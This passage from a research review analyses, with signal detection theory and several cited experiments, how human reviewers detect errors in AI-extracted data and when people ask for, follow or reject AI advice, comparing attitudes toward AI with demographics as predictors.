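The mix of tables could explain part of the difference in d′. A slightly lower criterion changes few decisions on a table that nearly everyone judges the same way, and more on a table that divides people. If the BlackBerry table was among the seven scored, most reviewers flagged one of the three right figures and only about one in ten flagged each of the other two, so attitudes could affect few of those decisions and more of the decisions about the wrong figures. A uniformly lower criterion would then add more catches than false flags, and would raise the calculated d′ by perhaps 0.04 or 0.05 with no change in anyone's ability to recognise errors. The remaining difference, about 0.08, could be due to chance.

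The other possibility is that some people did not check at all. Suppose that 9% of the favourable group accepted every figure unread and the other 91% behaved like the sceptics. The group would then flag 62% of wrong figures and 34% of right ones, almost exactly what the model predicts for it. Beck and colleagues argue that such behaviour was rare, because accuracy varied a great deal from table to table, and careless clicking would have evened it out. That argument rules out careless clicking by most people, but not by 9%. The researchers could test this by repeating the attitude analysis without the people who accepted all ten figures, whom they already excluded when they examined the effect of early errors. If the difference vanished, an employer could ignore attitudes and look for people who never flag anything.

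Whether sceptics recognise errors better is therefore undecided, though the estimates lean that way. They clearly flag more.

The same conversion applies to the other traits in Beck's model, and it affects how attitudes compare with demographics. The table shows how each group differs from its comparison group, with the baseline reviewer again as the starting point.

| Group and comparison group | Difference in d′ | Difference in c |
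|---|---|---|
| Attitude at or above the median v below | −0.13 | +0.14 |
| Men v women | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| Aged 35–54 v 18–34 | +0.08 | −0.09 |
| Aged 55 and over v 18–34 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Black v Asian American | −0.38 | +0.27 |
| White v Asian American | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Slowest quarter v fastest | +0.27 | −0.24 |

Sex hardly predicted missed errors, but it does predict sensitivity. Men flagged about as many figures as women and were slightly better at choosing which ones. Attitude still ranks above sex and age on sensitivity, but only by about 0.05, roughly one standard error, so the data don't show that it predicts recognition better than either. The gap in sensitivity between Black and Asian American reviewers is about three times as large as the gap between the two attitude groups. The warnings about the mix of tables and careless clicking also apply to these rows.

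On the estimated rates, the sceptic flags 7.3 percentage points more of the wrong figures than the favourable reviewer does, and 2.7 points more of the right ones. The two would therefore be equally accurate if 2.7 / (7.3 + 2.7), or 27%, of the figures were wrong. The experiment's error rate of 57% was far above that. At 5%, the favourable reviewer would be about 2 points more accurate, and the sceptic would be preferable only if a missed error did more than 7 times as much harm as a false flag. The break-even rate of 27% is uncertain because the difference in false flags is uncertain. Within that difference's usual margin of error, and with the difference in catches held fixed, the break-even rate could be anywhere from about 4% to about 40%.

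So the claim that sceptics are more accurate holds for AI that is wrong more often than right. It may well be false for a good extraction tool, even if sceptics still catch more of its errors.

### Seven judgments per person

Calculating d′ for each reviewer would allow a better analysis than group averages, but four wrong figures and three right ones are too few for that. The first problem is that someone who catches all four errors has an H of 1, and z(1) is infinite. A reviewer with the invented sceptic's true rates would get an infinite value on one measure or the other more than half the time.

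Researchers usually get round this by adding half a flag and one output to each count. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones:

H = (wrong outputs flagged + 0.5) / (wrong outputs + 1)

The same adjustment applies to the false-flag rate. A reviewer with seven correct judgments has an H of 4.5 / 5 = 0.90 and an F of 0.5 / 4 = 0.125, for a d′ of 2.43. One missed error would lower H to 0.70 and d′ to 1.67. That drop of 0.76 in d′ is about six times the estimated difference between sceptical and favourable reviewers.

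The correction makes the numbers finite, but they are still imprecise. With the invented sceptic's rates, the standard error of one person's d′ is about 1.0, as large as d′ itself. Reducing that error to 0.2 would require the person to judge about 90 wrong and 90 right outputs. In ordinary work with an error rate of 5%, a reviewer would have to check about 1,800 outputs to see 90 wrong ones.

### Changing the screen instead of the reviewer

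Differences between people are only one reason error detection varies. In *Humans Supervising Artificial Intelligence*, Braun, Greve and colleagues (2024) ran two online experiments on a job much like the emissions task, in which people confirmed or rejected information that an AI had extracted. They used signal detection theory to explain the results. The first experiment varied what people learned before the task, and the second varied how the screen presented the information during it. Both changes significantly affected how well people detected errors.

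Their abstract doesn't give the sizes of these effects, so we can't compare them with the effect of attitudes. But an employer can redesign a screen for every reviewer at once, whereas choosing sceptics shrinks the pool of candidates and helps only as far as scepticism predicts performance.

The design of the task can also shift the criterion while overall performance stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people assess hypotheses. People who see a recommendation judge it and the case at the same time, and whether the two seem to match affects how much evidence they require. People who got help assessing hypotheses kept thresholds similar to those of people working without AI.

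Beck and colleagues' reviewers also had a recommendation on the screen, and their criterion for flagging moved easily. Requiring them to type in the right value raised c by about 0.17 on the same conversion, slightly more than the difference between reviewers sceptical of AI and those favourable to it.

### When errors are rare

The shares of right and wrong outputs that reviewers flag probably depend on how often the AI errs, but the break-even rates above are based on fixed shares. As errors become rarer, an output that looks just as suspicious is more likely to be correct, so a sensible reviewer will want more evidence before flagging it.

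How much more follows from the theory. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best criterion from the frequency of errors, the reviewer's sensitivity and the payoffs. If the payoffs are simply the costs of the two mistakes, the reviewer should flag an output when the evidence favours "wrong" over "right" by more than

β = (1 − e) / e × (cost of a false flag / cost of a missed error)

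and the corresponding criterion is c = ln(β) / d′. With an error rate of 5% and equal costs, β is 19, so the evidence has to be 19 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. The table shows what the best criterion would mean for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.06, like the invented pair.

| Error rate | Cost of a missed error, in false flags | Best criterion (c) | Errors caught | Right outputs flagged |
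|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 1 | −0.27 | 79% | 40% |
| 25% | 1 | 1.04 | 31% | 6% |
| 5% | 1 | 2.78 | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 57% | 10 | −2.44 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 25% | 10 | −1.14 | 95% | 73% |
| 5% | 10 | 0.61 | 47% | 13% |

At an error rate of 5%, a reviewer of this ability maximises correct judgments by accepting almost everything, and so misses 99% of the errors. This would be a rational response to a badly chosen goal. A bonus for accuracy, like the one Beck and colleagues offered, would encourage reviewers to accept almost everything in any office where the AI is usually right. Even if a missed error is ten times as bad as a false flag, this reviewer's best strategy still misses more than half of the errors. A reviewer would need higher sensitivity to have both few misses and few false flags.

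Psychologists who study visual search have found that people adjust in the direction the theory predicts, even though they don't calculate β. People looking for a target, such as a weapon in a luggage scan, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. If this effect carries over to AI output, an experiment in which most figures were wrong underestimates the share of errors that both sceptics and enthusiasts would miss in ordinary work.

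It would also change how the two invented reviewers compare. Suppose both raise their criterion by 1 when errors become rare. The sceptic now catches 37% of errors and falsely flags 8.3% of right outputs, while the favourable reviewer catches 27% and flags 4.7%. The sceptic still catches about 10 percentage points more errors, but the gap in false flags has fallen from 10 points to under 4. At an error rate of 5%, the sceptic is now preferable if a missed error is more than about 7 times as bad as a false flag, compared with 19 times before. Readiness to flag is therefore more useful among reviewers who have grown complacent than the original example suggests.

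Whether sceptics would keep their lower criterion in such a job depends on why it is lower. One possibility is that they expect more errors. In the model, a reviewer who expects more errors should flag on weaker evidence, and even a very small difference in expectations could explain the gap between the two attitude groups. If an ideal reviewer with the sensitivity estimated from the emissions data expected 52.5% of figures to be wrong instead of 50%, their criterion would fall by 0.14, which is as much as the groups differ.

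The early figures in the experiment are some evidence against the explanation that sceptics flag more because they expect more errors. Seeing three wrong figures in a row should change a person's expectations by more than a couple of points, yet it hardly affected how readily reviewers flagged later figures. Unless many reviewers overlooked the early errors, sceptics may flag more for another reason, such as a stronger dislike of missing errors. Over months of checking, expectations should converge as reviewers learn how often the AI errs, and any extra flags caused by different expectations would then disappear. Those caused by a stronger dislike of missing errors could continue.

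## People using AI advice: who asks for it and who follows it when it is wrong

Reviewers in the emissions experiment did not choose whether to consult an AI, because the AI's figure was already on the screen. Chatbot users first decide whether to ask a question, then how much of the answer to use, and only some answers are wrong. Attitudes toward AI could affect asking for advice, following it and accepting wrong answers differently, and a reviewer's job involves only the last of these.

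In everyday use the three combine:

share of tasks with an AI error in the result = share of tasks on which the person asks × share of AI answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers the person accepts

Evidence that people with favourable attitudes toward AI use it more does not show that they would miss more errors when reviewing its answers. Suppose 10% of the AI's answers are wrong and everyone accepts half of the wrong answers they receive. An enthusiast who asks the AI for help on 60% of tasks ends up with AI errors in 3% of all tasks, and a sceptic who asks on 40% ends up with them in 2%. The enthusiast has 50% more AI errors, even though both are equally good at catching them.

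### Who asks

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured separately whether people asked for AI advice and whether they followed it. In their first experiment, 200 US adults planned four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. They could click a button to see advice that the researchers had generated beforehand with GPT-4. Before planning each event, they rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in their own planning and in the AI's information.

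People asked for advice on 81% of the events. Of the 200 people, 126 asked every time and 16 never did. An increase of one standard deviation in rated confidence in the AI predicted about 5 times the odds of asking (B = 1.64, p < 0.001), and the same increase in self-confidence predicted about one-fifth the odds (B = −1.68, p < 0.001).

These were ratings of the AI's help with one particular event. At the end, the researchers asked about more general beliefs, and they entered ten of those ratings together in a model of how often people had asked for the AI's help. Only two made a clear contribution. People who thought the AI had been helpful in the task had asked more (B = 8.85, p = 0.001), and people who thought they were good at planning events had asked less (B = −4.55, p < 0.001). But the helpfulness rating was about how much the AI had improved the person's plans in this experiment.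 People who had never pressed the button had little reason to give a high rating, so the best "attitude" predictor of asking partly reflected whether people had asked.

Broader opinions, such as whether generative AI generally gives accurate and helpful suggestions (p = 0.206), added no significant predictive power. This is only weak evidence that they don't matter, because the effects of ten overlapping ratings are hard to separate with 200 people, and favourable beliefs did go with more requests for advice when each rating was analysed separately.

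Demographics were poor predictors of who asked for AI advice. Men asked for it about 9 percentage points less often than women (p = 0.045), but with so many tests, this difference could easily be due to chance. Neither age (r = −0.12, p = 0.084) nor education (p = 0.097) was significantly related to asking.

A larger study found a clearer link between attitudes and AI use. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 498 US adults four small tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message, with a chatbot below the answer box. People used the chatbot on 47% of the tasks. They then rated four favourable statements about AI on a ten-point scale, for example that it will improve their lives or is positive for humanity. People with higher average ratings were more likely to have used the chatbot (β = 0.26, p < 0.001). If that coefficient is the change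 in log-odds per point, someone whose average was three points higher would have about 2.2 times the odds of using AI, which could mean using it on 59% of tasks rather than 40%.

The statement about expecting to use AI in the future partly measures habit, but it had the smallest coefficient of the four (0.19), so it probably didn't produce the whole result. The statement about improving one's life had the largest coefficient (0.24).

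Need for cognition, meaning how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, did not predict AI use (β = −0.07, p = 0.50). Yu and colleagues had expected people who enjoy it to do more of the tasks themselves. In a separate sample of 600 people who only made predictions, those with a low need for cognition expected help from either an AI or another person to save them more time. Attitude toward AI made no difference to the time people expected to save (p = 0.62). People who like AI therefore don't seem to use it more simply because they expect it to save more time.

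Yu and colleagues compared attitude with a thinking style, not with age or education. Using the chatbot also didn't necessarily mean following its advice. They counted anyone who entered a prompt as a user, and some people did so only out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had.

### Who follows

To measure how closely people followed the AI's advice, Colombatto and colleagues scored how similar the wording of each finished plan was to the advice, from 0 to 1. Many people who asked for advice copied almost all of it. Of the plans written after asking for advice, 53% scored above 0.8, compared with 5% of the plans by people who had declined it.

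None of the general beliefs about AI predicted how closely someone followed the advice (all p > 0.063). Neither did age (r = 0.00, p = 0.952), education (p = 0.228), sex (p > 0.108), employment status or sector. The one habit that predicted it was how often people used generative AI in daily life (r = 0.16, p = 0.033). Frequent users followed the advice slightly more closely, although they had not asked for it more often.

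Opinions of AI seem to have some bearing on whether people follow it. The confidence ratings that people gave before each event predicted similarity, which was 0.02 higher for each standard deviation of confidence in the AI (p = 0.008) and 0.03 lower for each standard deviation of self-confidence (p < 0.001). These effects were tiny, whereas the same two ratings had changed the odds of asking for advice fivefold.

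The analysis of who followed advice also leaves out the 16 people who never asked for it, and people who asked once contribute one plan where others contribute four. If the people who asked least were the most sceptical, the remaining sample has a narrower range of attitudes, which makes any relationship between attitudes and following advice harder to detect. The sample was also small. With 184 people, a correlation of 0.00 for age is compatible with a true value between about −0.14 and 0.14, which rules out a strong effect of age but not a weak one.

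Copying was usually sensible in this experiment because the advice was mostly good. Plans written with it contained 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it. A reviewer who accepts correct figures is likewise relying on good advice.

The researchers had put one hidden fault in the advice by deleting an important step from each piece. Anyone who wanted a complete plan had to notice that the step was missing, just as a reviewer checking five extracted figures has to notice that the AI skipped a sixth. The deleted step appeared in 15% of the plans by people who had asked for advice and 30% of the plans by people who had not.

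People who don't ask for advice might be better planners, so the second experiment assigned the advice at random. Of its 300 participants, 146 received advice for two events and 154 did not, and this time the researchers deleted three steps. People with advice supplied 18% of the missing steps, compared with 25% for people without it. Seeing the advice therefore made people overlook more of the missing steps, though the effect was smaller than the first experiment suggested.

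Confidence in the AI did not predict who supplied the missing steps in either experiment (p = 0.845 and p = 0.734). In the second, people more confident in their own planning supplied more of them (B = 0.05, p = 0.002), equally so with and without advice. This suggests that knowledge of the task helped, rather than opinion of the AI. But few people supplied the steps even when working alone, so the effect of any trait would be hard to detect. The researchers also tested only whether participants' general beliefs and demographics predicted asking for advice and copying it, not whether they predicted supplying the missing steps.

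### Who accepts a wrong label

A reviewer's work is closer to flagging a visible error than to supplying a missing step. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people played clinicians looking for an invented disease. Each tissue sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. An "AI" diagnosis appeared above each picture.

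People classified 60 samples with these labels. Ten labels were wrong, all on samples with the same 60-to-40 split, and people could see the correct answer by looking. They then classified 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its mistake. The researchers varied what people read about the AI beforehand. The table shows how often each group misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

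| Experiment and message | While the AI gave labels | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students): no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% of the recommendations … are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% of the recommendations … are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 online workers): no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 online workers): no warning | 35% | 24% |
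| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the first two experiments, a warning roughly halved how often people accepted wrong labels. In the first experiment, however, the group told about the 20% error rate did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the AI phase. Its advantage over the group told "80% correct" was not significant. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, but their data do not establish that this works better.

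The third experiment offers weaker support for warnings. People with the AI accepted about a third of its wrong labels whether or not they had read the warning. People without the AI got only 4% of the same samples wrong, so the AI caused nearly all of the other groups' errors. The warning seemed to help only later, when the AI was off and the unwarned group still differed significantly from people who had never had an AI, but the warned group did not.

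Where warnings worked, they helped people identify wrong advice rather than just reject more of everything. In the first experiment, people who knew about the 20% error rate rejected wrong labels 16 percentage points more often than the uninformed group. On equally difficult samples with correct labels, they made errors 7% of the time, compared with 5% for the uninformed group. In the emissions experiment, however, sceptical reviewers also rejected noticeably more correct figures. The cells in the first experiment were much easier to judge than the emissions tables, so a second look was usually enough to tell whether a label was right.

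People can evidently know that an AI makes mistakes and still accept a particular wrong answer. In the first experiment, the uninformed group accepted more wrong labels than either informed group, even though its estimate of the AI's error rate (22%) was the closest to the true rate (17%). In the second experiment, 82% of the people who had received no warning said they had noticed errors.

### Who gives way to an assistant that argues

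In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, and then discuss five of them with an advisor. In most conditions the advisor was a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the person's answer.

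Whether people were told the correct answer after each conversation mattered most. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. An assistant that had been wrong four times in a row talked 21% of students out of their correct answer if they had received feedback, and 48% if they had not. Without feedback, an assistant with a perfect record talked 38% out of their correct answer, which was not significantly different from the 48%.

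This fits the possibility that early errors hardly affected later flagging in the emissions experiment because some reviewers had overlooked them.

Jones and colleagues also looked for traits that made people easier to persuade. Students in the first three experiments had filled in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Across those experiments, students who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded (p = 0.005). Most of this effect came from one of the questionnaire's ten parts, need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Students one standard deviation higher in need for cognition were 3.9 points less likely to be persuaded (p = 0.005).

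That trait made no difference to who used a chatbot in the study by Yu and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because people who like to think may consult an AI as readily as anyone else and then examine its argument more closely. But the studies used different questionnaires and very different tasks. The persuasion analysis also combines true and false advice, adjusting for whether the advice was true, so it does not show that these people were especially good at resisting false advice.

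The 27-point difference associated with feedback (21% versus 48%) is also about seven times as large as the difference associated with one standard deviation of need for cognition.

The results from conversations overstate the danger for someone who only reviews the AI's outputs. In the third experiment, some people saw just a one-line message stating the AI's answer, much as a reviewer sees an extracted figure on a screen. On the last question, which was one people felt sure about, 17% of them switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. In the first two experiments, the last question was one people were unsure about, and those who had a conversation switched far more often than in the third.

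Recognising that a text comes from an AI is a different skill from recognising that it is wrong, so attitudes could predict the first without predicting how well reviewers catch errors. In the fourth experiment, which also used human advisors, 94% of the people who had talked to the language model recognised it as an AI, but it still persuaded 69% of them on the last question.

### Trust measured after the task

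The tissue-sample experiments provide the most direct evidence that opinions of AI are linked to accepting wrong advice. After the task, Vicente and Matute asked people how far they trusted AI in healthcare, on a scale from 1 to 9. In all three experiments, people who had accepted more wrong labels reported more trust, with correlations of 0.37, 0.35 and 0.42. A correlation of 0.35 means that the two measures share about 12% of their variance. No demographic variable predicted how closely people copied the event plans nearly as strongly.

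These correlations are hard to interpret because people were asked about their trust in the AI after they had seen its labels. Trust may have led them to accept the labels. But people who missed the wrong labels would have thought the AI was excellent, which would have given them good reason to trust it afterwards. People may also have reported trust to justify having gone along with the AI.

The third experiment allows a partial check, because one group did the whole task without AI. Its average trust in medical AI was 5.79, compared with 6.24 and 6.31 in the two groups that had worked with the AI, and the three differed significantly (p = 0.023). Since the researchers assigned the groups at random, this suggests that about ten minutes with an AI that was wrong one time in six made people trust medical AI slightly more. The evidence is weaker in the fairest comparison, between the group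 without AI and the group with AI that had read the same warning (6.24). They differed by only 0.45 points, about 1.6 standard errors.

Some of the correlation of 0.42 probably reflects trust that people brought to the task, though the data can't show how much. Experience during the task could have produced all of it, but only with large shifts in trust. Suppose that half of the people overlooked the wrong labels, half caught them, and the two halves started with equal trust. They would have to finish about 1.6 points apart. Since trust rose by half a point on average, it would have to rise by about 1.3 points among those who overlooked the errors and fall by about 0.3 among those who caught them. Shifts of that size are possible but large for such a short task.

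Other experiments also show that such ratings can change quickly. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people rated on a seven-point scale how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in real life. After five conversations, each followed by feedback, the average rating was 4.1 for the assistant that had been right in the first four and 2.5 for the one that had been wrong in the first four. Without feedback, the ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, and the difference was not significant. In the second event-planning experiment, people randomly assigned to receive advice were afterwards more confident in the AI's information about that event (p < 0.001). Colombatto and colleagues found no significant carry-over to a later event, though, so people's ratings of help they have just received seem to change more easily than their expectations of AI in general.

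The same problem affects the link between attitudes and use, because Yu and colleagues also put their attitude questions at the end. In another of their experiments, with 592 people, some had to use AI for two tasks and others had to work alone. When they could choose afterwards, those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. If two tasks can change behaviour and beliefs about speed, four tasks might change how people answer a question about whether AI will improve their work. Answers about whether AI is good for humanity should be harder to change, and they predicted use almost as well as answers to the other attitude questions.

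Asking about attitudes both before and after the task would show how much the task changed them. Beck and colleagues asked a week before their emissions task, and their results suggest that favourable reviewers missed about 7 percentage points more errors than sceptical ones. This is much smaller than the difference in acceptance that the trust ratings in the medical task imply. The two results may differ partly because the tasks were different and partly because of the order in which people answered the questions. Since the emissions study measured attitudes beforehand, it is the better guide to what a questionnaire could predict about a reviewer who has not yet started work.

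## Aircraft identification in nine countries: AI knowledge, attitudes and education

The event-planning experiment by Colombatto and colleagues was too small to rule out weak effects of age or education on following AI advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a far larger sample of 9,016 adults, about 1,000 from each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the UK and the US. The samples represented the adult population, except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults. The final article appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in March 2024, but the survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a general-purpose chatbot. It is therefore evidence about how people treated "an AI algorithm" when few of them had knowingly worked with one.

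### Answering before hearing the advice

People used an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer and part of the aircraft hidden.

After most answers, a "team member" gave its own identification, and people could then keep their answer or change it. The team member was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. The researchers scripted the advice and decided at random whether it was right. In about one in nine rounds, people got no advice and could not change their answer.

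The task was hard. People got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. The standard deviation was 1.21, barely more than the 1.12 expected from guessing alone. In the harder rounds, the picture could completely hide one of the identifying features, so nobody could check the advice against it.

### The curve relating AI knowledge to reliance

Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate how much they have. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot would rely on it about as much as they should.

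The study measured "AI background" with an index from 0 to 1. The index gave 40% of the weight to experience (programming, using applications such as translation tools, and recognising those applications as AI), 40% to familiarity (how much a person had heard, read or learned about AI) and 20% to knowledge. Knowledge was tested with two quiz questions, and only 25 of the 9,016 people answered both fully correctly. One question asked for the types of AI, and the right answer named three ways of training a model. The index therefore measures exposure and vocabulary more than an understanding of when AI goes wrong.

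The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with no AI background, rose to 25%, and fell to 16% at the top of the index. The three components gave similar curves:

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Whole index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The curve for the whole index comes from two statistically significant coefficients, 1.289 (standard error 0.483) for the score and −1.547 (0.653) for its square. They put the peak at a score of 0.42, which is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547). But three quarters of people scored below about 0.31, so for most of the sample the fitted curve only rises, from 20% to 24%. It falls to 16% at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where the curve is at 19%.

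If the scores were roughly normal, only about one person in ten would have scored above the peak. A significant squared term shows that the rise in reliance slows, but not that reliance then falls, because a curve that levelled off could also produce one. The evidence that a little AI knowledge goes with more reliance is therefore stronger than the evidence that reliance falls again among people who know a lot. Horowitz and Kahn also plotted unadjusted averages, which peaked earlier, at around 0.2.

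The regression that produced the curve uses only about two thirds of the rounds with AI advice, apparently because many people gave no political position or answered "don't know" to statements about AI. Those who answered "don't know" probably included many of the people who knew least about AI, and the theory was meant to explain those people's distrust.

### Age, sex, education and attitude

Horowitz and Kahn measured attitudes with seven statements, four favourable to AI and three unfavourable. People rated them after the aircraft task, so the task could have influenced their answers.

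For all seven of the paper's regressions, the table gives the coefficients for changing an answer. The first three rows show changes in the probability, so 0.030 means 3 percentage points, and the other four show changes in the log-odds. An asterisk marks p < 0.05. The interpretation of the coefficients for sex assumes that women are coded 1, as in the paper's summary statistics.

| Adviser, and measure of AI background in the model | Age (per year) | Sex (women v men) | Education (per level, 0–5) | Attitude |
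|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rounds, none | −0.000 | 0.030* | 0.005* | not included |
| AI, none | −0.000* | 0.035* | 0.007* | not included |
| Human, none | −0.000 | 0.034* | 0.005* | not included |
| AI, familiarity | −0.000 | 0.225* | 0.025 | −0.349* |
| AI, knowledge | −0.001 | 0.211* | 0.043* | −0.203 |
| AI, experience | −0.001 | 0.206* | 0.044* | −0.223 |
| AI, whole index | −0.000 | 0.218* | 0.036* | −0.274 |

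Women and more educated people changed their answers more often, while age made almost no difference. The coefficients for attitude are negative, which would mean that people favourable to AI followed it less, but Horowitz and Kahn report that favourable people followed it more. The researchers may have reversed the scale for the regression, or the relationship may have changed direction once they adjusted for AI background, which was related to favourable attitudes.

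The effect of attitude was small, whatever its direction. In the last model, at a switching rate of 23%, women changed about 3.9 percentage points more of their answers than men. For the other traits, a fair equivalent is the difference between a person one standard deviation above the average and a person one standard deviation below it. This difference is about 3.1 points for AI background, 2.0 for education, 1.5 for attitude (if its scale runs from 0 to 1) and less than 0.3 for age. Attitude ranks below sex and education as a predictor of switching, but its gap with sex is only about 1.9 standard errors, and its gap with education is well within the margin of error.

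None of these traits predicts much about an individual. For rounds with AI advice, the linear model with age, sex, education, practice score, difficulty and country, but not attitude, explains 1.5% of the variance in switching.

Unlike the emissions experiment, this one included a human analyst for comparison. Women changed their answers more than men did, by 3.4 points with the human adviser and 3.5 points with the AI. The coefficients for education were also close. Sex and education therefore seem to predict openness to advice in general. Horowitz and Kahn give no coefficient for attitude with the human adviser, so attitude can't be compared in the same way.

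Attitude did affect how people used information about the AI. People with above-average trust in AI changed their answers more often when the AI was described as extensively tested than when it was not. The description made less difference to people with below-average trust.

### Why switching is a poor measure of error detection

With two possible answers, changing one's mind can mean four things:

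| | Adviser is right | Adviser is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answer is right | Adviser agrees; changing spoils a right answer | Adviser disagrees; changing is a missed error |
| First answer is wrong | Adviser disagrees; changing is good use of advice | Adviser agrees; changing catches the error |

Suppose two people each disagree with an AI 40 times, and the AI is right in 20 of those cases. One switches to the AI's answer in 16 of the cases where it is right and 4 of those where it is wrong. The other switches in 10 of each. Both switch half the time, but the first accepts 20% of the wrong advice and the second accepts 50%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, makes the same objection to counting agreement with an AI. It defines appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference.

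Skill at the task also changes how often a person should switch. When half of the advice is right, the adviser is wrong in disagreements as often as the person's first answers are right overall. Someone who identifies 80% of aircraft correctly should therefore reject the advice in 80% of disagreements, while someone who is guessing has no reason to reject it more often than accept it. Women's higher switching rate could mean that they missed more of the adviser's errors, made better use of its corrections, or both.

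In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people chose which of two countries had the larger population, and the AI always recommended the country they hadn't chosen. The AI was therefore wrong exactly when the person was right, so the design can't separate people's response to the AI's accuracy from the effect of their own knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn avoided this problem by randomizing whether the advice was right, but their main regressions still pool switches to the right answer with switches to the wrong one.

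A figure in the paper's appendix does separate the two, scoring a change from wrong to right as 100 and a change from right to wrong as 0. Among people who got fewer than three practice rounds right, the average score rose from about 50 to nearly 70 as AI background increased. If half of their first answers were right, a score of 70 means they followed right advice a little over twice as often as wrong advice when the advice contradicted their answer. This suggests that people with more AI background were better at choosing when to switch. However, few people scored high on the AI background index, and the figure does not break the results down in the same way by attitude, age, sex or education.

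### The same task at West Point

In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked directly at wrong advice. In May 2025, they gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice by looking.

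After adjustment for the other traits, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of the rounds with wrong AI advice (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% for the public sample (15.0% to 21.3%). The real difference in missed errors may be larger because, judging by the number of rounds analysed, these rounds appear to include some where the person's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed, so there was no right answer to give up. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, and the public sample got 52%. If their first answers in the main task were about as accurate, cadets gave up roughly 11% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and the public sample gave up roughly 35%.

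No other trait in the model predicted following wrong advice. The table shows the coefficients on the log-odds scale.

| Trait | Coefficient (standard error) |
|---|---|
| West Point v public | −0.937 (0.371)* |
| Attitude toward AI | 0.071 (0.116) |
| AI background | 0.069 (0.116) |
| Practice score | −0.067 (0.120) |
| Age | 0.120 (0.107) |
| Sex (women v men) | 0.071 (0.201) |

These results are weak evidence against an effect of attitude. The standard errors suggest that Kahn and colleagues standardised every predictor except sex and West Point, so the coefficient for attitude would be the effect of one standard deviation, with a confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.30. Beck's estimate from the emissions data is 0.323 between the two halves of the attitude scale, or about 0.20 per standard deviation, which is well inside that interval. The model also provides little evidence about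 age or education, because all the participants were between 18 and 26 and had been to university. It includes only a linear term for AI background, so it doesn't test the curve.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage. Cadets had more AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but AI background made no detectable difference in the model. The cadets were also all in the United States, had passed a selective admissions process and took the survey three years after the other respondents.

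The cadets' attitudes were slightly more favourable than the public sample's (0.61 against 0.59), but they followed wrong advice less than half as often. They were more likely to find AI exciting, but also more doubtful of its accuracy. Among cadets, those who disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while in the public sample those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27. A general attitude score can therefore hide people's beliefs about AI's accuracy, which seem most relevant to checking its output.

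### AI knowledge in the chatbot era

More recent research gives little reason to assume that people who know more about AI catch more of its errors, although most of it doesn't measure error detection. Futurism's *Mirror World* describes an experiment by the marketing professor Stephanie Tully and colleagues, in which 234 undergraduates said whether they would use AI to help write four papers. Those who scored lower on AI literacy were more willing to use it, but this result doesn't show who is better at spotting its errors.

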